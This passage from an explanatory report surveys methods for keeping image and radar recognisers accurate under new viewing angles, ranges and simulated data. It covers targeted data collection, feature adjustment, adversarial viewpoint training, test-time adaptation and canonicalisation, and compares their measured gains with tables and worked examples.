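In the long-range example above, accuracy fell from 90% at close range to 40% at long range. Retraining raised the long-range figure to 70%, recovering 60% of the loss. Engineers also have to retest the model at familiar angles, because some remedies lower accuracy there.

### Choosing which images to collect

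Training on labelled images from the new conditions is the most reliable remedy where engineers can get them. De Fauw and colleagues, for example, needed only 152 newly outlined scans to adapt their two-stage retinal system to an unfamiliar scanner. But every extra flight or recording session costs money, so the choice of angles and ranges matters.

A sensible way to choose angles is to keep the largest angle gap small. Suppose a drone works at depression angles from 0° to 90° and the budget covers images at three angles. Images at 0°, 45° and 90° leave some views 22.5° from the nearest image, while images at 15°, 45° and 75° leave none more than 15° away. In general, k angles spaced this way over a span S leave a largest gap of S/(2k). Shaya's radar results support spreading a fixed number of images over several angles, but accuracy fell fastest towards steep views, so a radar team should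 probably space its angles more closely at the steep end.

Training images are best collected at ranges spaced by equal ratios rather than equal steps, because the number of pixels across an object halves each time the range doubles. It halves between 100 m and 200 m, but doesn't halve again until 400 m. A team that must cover 100 m to 1,600 m could collect images at about 140, 280, 570 and 1,130 m. No object would then appear more than about 1.4 times larger or smaller than in the nearest training images. Shrinking close-up photographs can imitate a longer range with little effort, but it doesn't add the effects of turbulence or camera shake.

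Sometimes very little new data is enough. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, worked with a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and controls a robot arm. In a simulator, the model completed 48.5% of its tasks from new camera positions. The researchers then gave it one human demonstration of each task in the new conditions. They left the model itself unchanged and learned just two numbers, γ and β, for each of its 2,048 image features F:

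new feature = (1 + γ)F + β

Success rose to 87.1%. Small adjustments inside the part of the model that processes images raised it slightly more, to 90.8%. The original model succeeded 96.2% of the time when only the lighting changed. Assuming the original model would do about as well with a familiar camera, the demonstrations recovered nearly 90% of the loss.

This experiment measured robot control, and each test repeated a task from the demonstrations, so a recogniser may well gain less. But the result suggests that much of the loss came from a consistent change in the features, since the same two numbers per feature corrected every image.

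### Simulated radar images

An army cannot freely collect radar images of a foreign missile launcher, but it may have a 3D model of one. A simulator can use the model to produce radar images from any angle. However, simulated images differ from measured ones, so there is a distribution shift as soon as a recogniser trained on them goes into use.

The best-known public test of this shift is SAMPLE, a dataset the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019. It has 1,345 pairs of images, one measured and one simulated, showing the same type of military vehicle from the same angle. The pairs cover ten vehicle types at depression angles from 14° to 17°. In the usual test, researchers train on 806 simulated images at 14° to 16° and test on 539 measured images at 17°. *IRASNet* (2024) also uses a version in which the simulated training images cover the same angles as the measured test images,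 so each test image has a simulated counterpart in the training set.

Even SAMPLE's matched pairs of simulated and real radar images differ slightly. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), the simulated vehicles stand on a uniform, randomly rough surface, which changes the brightness of the ground and the strength of the speckle (grainy noise).

In other ways, SAMPLE is too easy. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that SAMPLE's developers used 3D models of the actual vehicles in the measured images. They also shifted each measured image to centre the vehicle exactly as in its simulated counterpart, which nobody could do for a vehicle whose identity and angle were unknown. The image pairs cover only 70° of azimuth, which leaves out views from directly in front, behind and the side.

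Accuracy depends heavily on these advantages. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) reports that one team combined several techniques for improving generalisation and reached almost 95% accuracy on SAMPLE's measured images, but accuracy dropped to 66% in a slightly less favourable scenario.

Camus and colleagues at the French company Scalian and the French defence ministry tried to make their own test more realistic. They downloaded one ready-made 3D model of each of the ten MSTAR vehicles and gave the surfaces generic radar properties. Their simulator, Salsa, produced 21,600 images at depression angles of 16°, 17° and 18° in about seven minutes on one graphics card. During training, they randomly varied the resolution, noise, background and vehicle position, and added small disturbances calculated to mislead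 the network. They then tested the network on measured images at 15°.

How they simulated the ground made a large difference, because radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground beneath it:

| Ground in the simulated images | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|
| No reflections between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Perfectly flat | 79.4% |
| One rough surface (nine versions) | 82.3–86.4% |
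| Random mixture of the nine | 86.5% |

Averaging the answers of five networks trained on the mixture gave 87%. Networks trained on measured images score about 99%, usually on a slightly easier test with only one version of each vehicle. Clues in MSTAR's backgrounds can't explain much of this gap, since Shaya's network scored 98.5% with most of the background blacked out. A likelier cause is that the 3D models differ from the measured vehicles in some details.

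The 87% may be a little high, because Camus and colleagues compared simulator settings by their accuracy on the same measured images they used for this result. More importantly, the test angle was only 1° from the nearest simulated angle. An army would want simulation to fill in views it has never measured, such as a launcher at 45° or 60°, which this experiment didn't test. MSTAR has measured images of three vehicles at 45°, so a small test would be possible.

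Generated data can also be much simpler than this. For instance, resizing the cars in German lidar scans used for training removed much of the accuracy loss on American roads.

### Training on the hardest views

Engineers can use 3D models of ordinary objects to add rendered views to a collection of training photographs. Choosing these views at random is wasteful, because the network may already recognise many of them. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called VIAT, which searches for views that the network gets wrong and trains it on those.

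The first step is to fit a neural radiance field to pictures of each object, which is a small network that can redraw the object from any direction. For each object, the program then looks for a distribution p of viewpoints v at which the classifier's loss is high. Training adjusts the classifier's weights W to lower the loss on pictures from those viewpoints, mixed with ordinary photographs. The two parts pull in opposite directions:

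minimise over W: the sum over objects of max over p [expected loss at v drawn from p + λH(p)]

H(p) is the entropy of the distribution, which increases as the viewpoints spread out. Without this term, the search could settle on a single bad viewpoint, and the network would learn to handle only that one. Repeating the whole search after every round of training would take too long, so the program updates the viewpoints of only one object per class each time.

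Ruan and colleagues used 1,000 3D models from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained on nine models in each class and kept the tenth for testing. A ResNet-50 network gave these results:

| Rendered views added to training | Ordinary photographs | Hardest rendered views |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 9.0% |
| Usual views | 85.8% | 19.3% |
| Random views | 85.8% | 33.5% |
| Views found by VIAT | 85.7% | 59.6% |

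Random views produced about half of the gain and the search produced the rest, without reducing accuracy on ordinary photographs. The network also seems to have learned more about each class than AlexNet did in Alcorn and colleagues' test, where training on one bus helped very little with another. This may be because the network had nine examples per class instead of one.

Accuracy improved far less on real images. VIAT raised it from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet's photographs of household objects, and by an average of about 2 points on videos of five kinds of real object. ObjectNet's pictures are also cluttered, which training on new viewpoints wouldn't fix, so failure to handle viewpoint isn't the only reason the gain there was small. But much of what the network learned was probably specific to rendered pictures. The 9.0% also overstates how bad the original problem usually is, because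 it comes from views that a program chose for being hard.

*Omniview-Tuning* (2024) has the same goal for models that match pictures with text. It trains them to produce similar features for an object seen from different angles. It adjusts only a small share of the parameters, 6.6 million of 151 million in one version. That version's accuracy rose by 22.4 points to 59.5% on ImageNet-V+, a benchmark of about 100,000 rendered pictures from hard viewpoints, and by 1.3 points to 67.8% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Two other versions gained 17.5 and 16.6 points on ImageNet-V+.

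Ruan and colleagues created ImageNet-V+ with their own search method, and a network they trained with VIAT scored 75.5% on it. The benchmark's 1,000 objects appear to be the same ones they used for VIAT, so the network had trained on nine-tenths of them. Since all the pictures are rendered, high scores may not carry over to photographs, as the ObjectNet result shows.

### Domain generalisation

VIAT works only if engineers know that the viewpoint will change. Domain-generalisation methods are meant to help with changes that nobody has specified. They need labelled training images from several known conditions, such as three scanners or three depression angles. Ordinary training lowers the average loss across these conditions. One alternative lowers the loss in the condition where it is highest, and another adds a penalty when the features from different conditions have different averages.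 Researchers hope that whatever is stable across the known conditions will also be stable in a new one.

Two large comparisons from 2020 were discouraging. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed and found that no specialised method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than about a point on average. They also argued that a method is incomplete if it doesn't specify how to choose its settings without images from the new conditions. Koh and colleagues tried several specialised methods on the WILDS datasets, and none was consistently better than ordinary training.

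Penalizing feature differences between a few known conditions may do little to help a network under a new one. The network can have matching features at viewing angles of 15°, 30° and 45° and still fail at 60°, because the penalty doesn't use any images at 60°.

Both comparisons predate most foundation models, so they don't show whether the finding still holds in 2026. More recent results support a narrower version of it. The fall from 95% to 66% on simulated radar data suggests that the benefits of general techniques can depend heavily on the test. Methods built for one known change have done better. For example, fine-tuning made pathology models produce similar features for the same tissue on different scanners. Well-tuned ordinary training is therefore still the right baseline for any method meant to handle changes in general.

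### Shifting the features back

A drone in service collects plenty of unlabeled footage from new angles, and test-time adaptation is an attempt to use it. The simplified scanner example above shows how this could work. If a new scanner adds the same list of numbers to the features of every slide, subtracting that list restores the original features. LATER, a method that Xia and colleagues proposed along with their drone-video benchmark, applies this idea to viewing angle.

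The difficulty is that some of the shift may lie along directions that the classifier uses to tell actions apart, and subtracting it there could blur the differences. LATER therefore starts by estimating which directions those are. It trains the network on low-angle videos with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction:

W′ = W + (γ/r)BA

A and B are thin matrices, γ sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can use. The columns of the B matrices show which directions in the final features the training changed, and LATER treats these as task-relevant. The procedure is then as follows:

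1. Average the features of all the training videos to get μₛ.
2. As unlabelled videos arrive from the new angle, keep a running average of their features, μₜ. The estimated shift is μₜ − μₛ.
3. Remove the part of the shift that lies along the task-relevant directions. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, the remainder is (I − UUᵀ)(μₜ − μₛ).
4. Subtract the remainder from the features of the current video and classify the result.

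Suppose there are two features, and only the first is task-relevant. The training average is (0, 0) and the steep-view average is (1, 3), so the shift is (1, 3). Removing the task-relevant part of the shift leaves a remainder of (0, 3). Subtracting this remainder from a steep-view video with features (2, 4) gives (2, 1). Subtracting the whole shift would give (1, 1), which halves the task-relevant feature.

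The method is cheap, since the weights don't change during use, but the gain is small:

| Method | Accuracy at 0–30° | Accuracy above 40° |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (MViTv2-B) | 66.45% | 33.94% |
| LATER, rank 16 | 67.06% | 35.55% |
| LATER, rank 4 | 62.42% | 37.97% |
| Subtracting the whole shift | 63.29% | 36.23% |

LATER's standard version recovered 1.61 of the 32.51 points that the ordinary network had lost, or about 5%. The gain amounts to only 50 videos out of 3,100, and some of it may come from training with LoRA rather than from subtracting the shift.

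A uniform correction can't do much if the new angle changes each action differently. Seen from above, a kick may lose most of its visible movement while a wave of the arms loses little, so subtracting the same list of numbers can't correct both. Subtraction also can't restore information about a leg hidden behind the body. An equally simple correction achieved far more in the robot experiment, but it was learned from labelled demonstrations.

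The choice of protected directions could be part of the problem. LATER learns them from low-angle videos alone, so they may include shortcuts that work only at low angles, and protecting them would preserve the shortcuts. This would explain why subtracting the whole shift and using a lower rank, which gives the network less room to specialise, both worked better on steep views. Both changes lowered scores by about 4 points at the familiar angles. A drone that records its camera angle could avoid that loss by using the stronger correction only on steep views.

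The running average can also cause errors. When the first video arrives, μₜ is just that video's features, so the correction replaces everything outside the protected directions with the training average. More videos make the estimate steadier, but only if their mix of actions is similar to the training set's. If a drone spends an hour filming people digging, the average will reflect digging as well as the camera angle, and LATER will partly subtract both. Xia and colleagues' test doesn't reveal this weakness, because all 155 actions appear in nearly the same proportions as in training.

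### Searching for a more typical view

Test-time canonicalisation changes the image instead of the recogniser. It generates many versions of the image, picks the most typical one and classifies that. People may do something similar when they mentally rotate an object in an unusual pose.

Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, call their version FoCal. To vary the viewpoint, they use a generative model called TRELLIS, which builds a 3D object from a single picture, and they redraw that object from 60 directions. Two foundation models then score how typical each picture x looks:

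E(x) = γ₁·E_CLIP(x) + γ₂·E_diffusion(x)

The program gives each version of the picture two scores, and lower is better. The first comes from CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and is low when the version clearly resembles one of the listed categories. The second comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that learned to remove noise from pictures. The program adds noise to the version and measures how badly the generator predicts that noise. The error tends to be smaller for typical pictures. An ordinary classifier then labels the version with the lowest total score.

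Singhal and colleagues tested FoCal on rendered objects from 36 viewpoints each. On the worst viewpoint for each object, it raised accuracy from 12.0% to 62.0%. The researchers had picked those viewpoints because the classifier did badly on them, so almost any other view would have helped, and a generated view chosen at random already gave 56.2%. Searching for a typical view had a larger advantage over random choice across the range of viewpoints they tested, averaging 79.5% compared with 67.8%. TRELLIS had also been trained on pictures from Objaverse, the collection that supplied the test objects, so it may have been unusually good at reconstructing them.

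The results on real video frames are similar. Among frames where the classifier gave the correct label a probability below 0.3, its accuracy was 5.7%. FoCal raised this to 49.5%, but simply rotating the 2D image by a random angle raised it to 38.8%.

Canonicalisation can also reduce accuracy on images that needed no correction. In a separate test with in-plane rotations, FoCal raised a standard network's accuracy on randomly rotated ImageNet photographs from 58.8% to 71.2%, but lowered its accuracy on upright ones from 79.4% to 72.7%. Applying FoCal to every image would therefore lower overall accuracy unless more than about 35% of the images were randomly rotated. Singhal and colleagues suggest applying it only when necessary. In an early experiment, they could tell upright images from rotated ones 95% of the time.

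Each 3D search took 13.3 seconds on a powerful graphics card, far too long for a moving car. Even for flat images, trying eight rotations with five steps of the image generator takes about 56 times as much computing as classifying the image once. The program can score the versions in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the total amount of computing.

A steep view is harder to redraw than a flat rotation, because the generator has to invent surfaces hidden from the camera. From a picture of a lorry's roof, it might build a convincing bus. The classifier would then label this typical-looking picture as a bus, probably with high confidence. An analyst should therefore see the original image as well as the redrawn one.

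### Changing how people use the recogniser

If none of these remedies is good enough, an operator can restrict the recogniser to the conditions in which it has passed a test. Shaya's network trained at 45° averaged 62.5% over the four depression angles. If it were used only at 30° and 45°, it would average about 81% but give no answer at the other two. This is acceptable for a survey aircraft that can fly the route again at a better angle. It is much less useful in a war, where an opponent who knows the limits can try to stay outside them.

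Adding another sensor can reduce errors without leaving images unclassified. If two sensors make independent errors and the two possible objects are equally common, a system can combine the sensors' probabilities by multiplying their odds. For example, if a camera gives "tank" a probability of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) and a radar gives it 0.7 (about 2.3 to 1), the combined odds are about 9.3 to 1, or a probability of 0.90.

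Combining sensors by multiplying their odds can give the wrong answer when one of them is overconfident. Suppose the vehicle is a tank and the camera, at an unfamiliar angle, gives "lorry" a probability of 0.98, while the radar gives "tank" 0.7. Multiplying the odds leaves "tank" with a probability of less than 0.05, so the camera's error outweighs the radar's correct answer. If the camera were known to be only 55% reliable at this angle and the system used 0.55 instead, "tank" would win with 0.66. Combining sensors therefore requires testing each one under the new conditions.

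Human review has limits too. If a system processes 10,000 images a day and sends a fifth of them to analysts, reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes nearly 17 hours. Analysts also make mistakes. In the Maven tests that Bloomberg reported, they identified 84% of objects correctly. If they see the recogniser's answer first, they may be inclined to accept it. If the system refers only low-confidence images, analysts will never see its confident errors, so it should also refer a random sample of the rest.

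### Comparing the gains

The table lists the measured gains but doesn't rank them, because the tasks range from robot control to radar and several tests used views chosen for being hard, which leaves more room for improvement. The shares marked with an asterisk are rough because the familiar and unfamiliar scores come from different kinds of images or different tests. For the robot, the familiar score is its success under changed lighting, and for FoCal's rendered views it is FoCal's own accuracy on the easiest viewpoints.

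| Method | New data needed | Tested on | Accuracy before and after | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature adjustment (Li and colleagues) | One labelled demonstration per task | Simulated robot tasks | 48.5% → 90.8% | 89%* |
| Simulated ground reflections (Camus and colleagues) | 3D models | Measured radar images | 77.9% → 86.5% | 40%* |
| VIAT (Ruan and colleagues) | 3D models or pictures from many angles | Hardest rendered views | 9.0% → 59.6% | 66%* |
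| VIAT | Same as above | ObjectNet photographs | 35.9% → 37.4% | 3%* |
| *Omniview-Tuning* | Pictures of objects from many angles | Hard rendered views | 37.1% → 59.5% | 76%* |
| LATER (Xia and colleagues) | Unlabelled videos from the new angle | Drone videos above 40° | 33.9% → 35.6% | 5% |
| FoCal (Singhal and colleagues) | None | Worst rendered views | 12.0% → 62.0% | 61%* |
| FoCal | None | Randomly rotated photographs | 58.8% → 71.2% | 60% |
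| Use only at 30° and 45° | None | Radar images at four angles | 62.5% → 80.6% | None: half the images get no answer |
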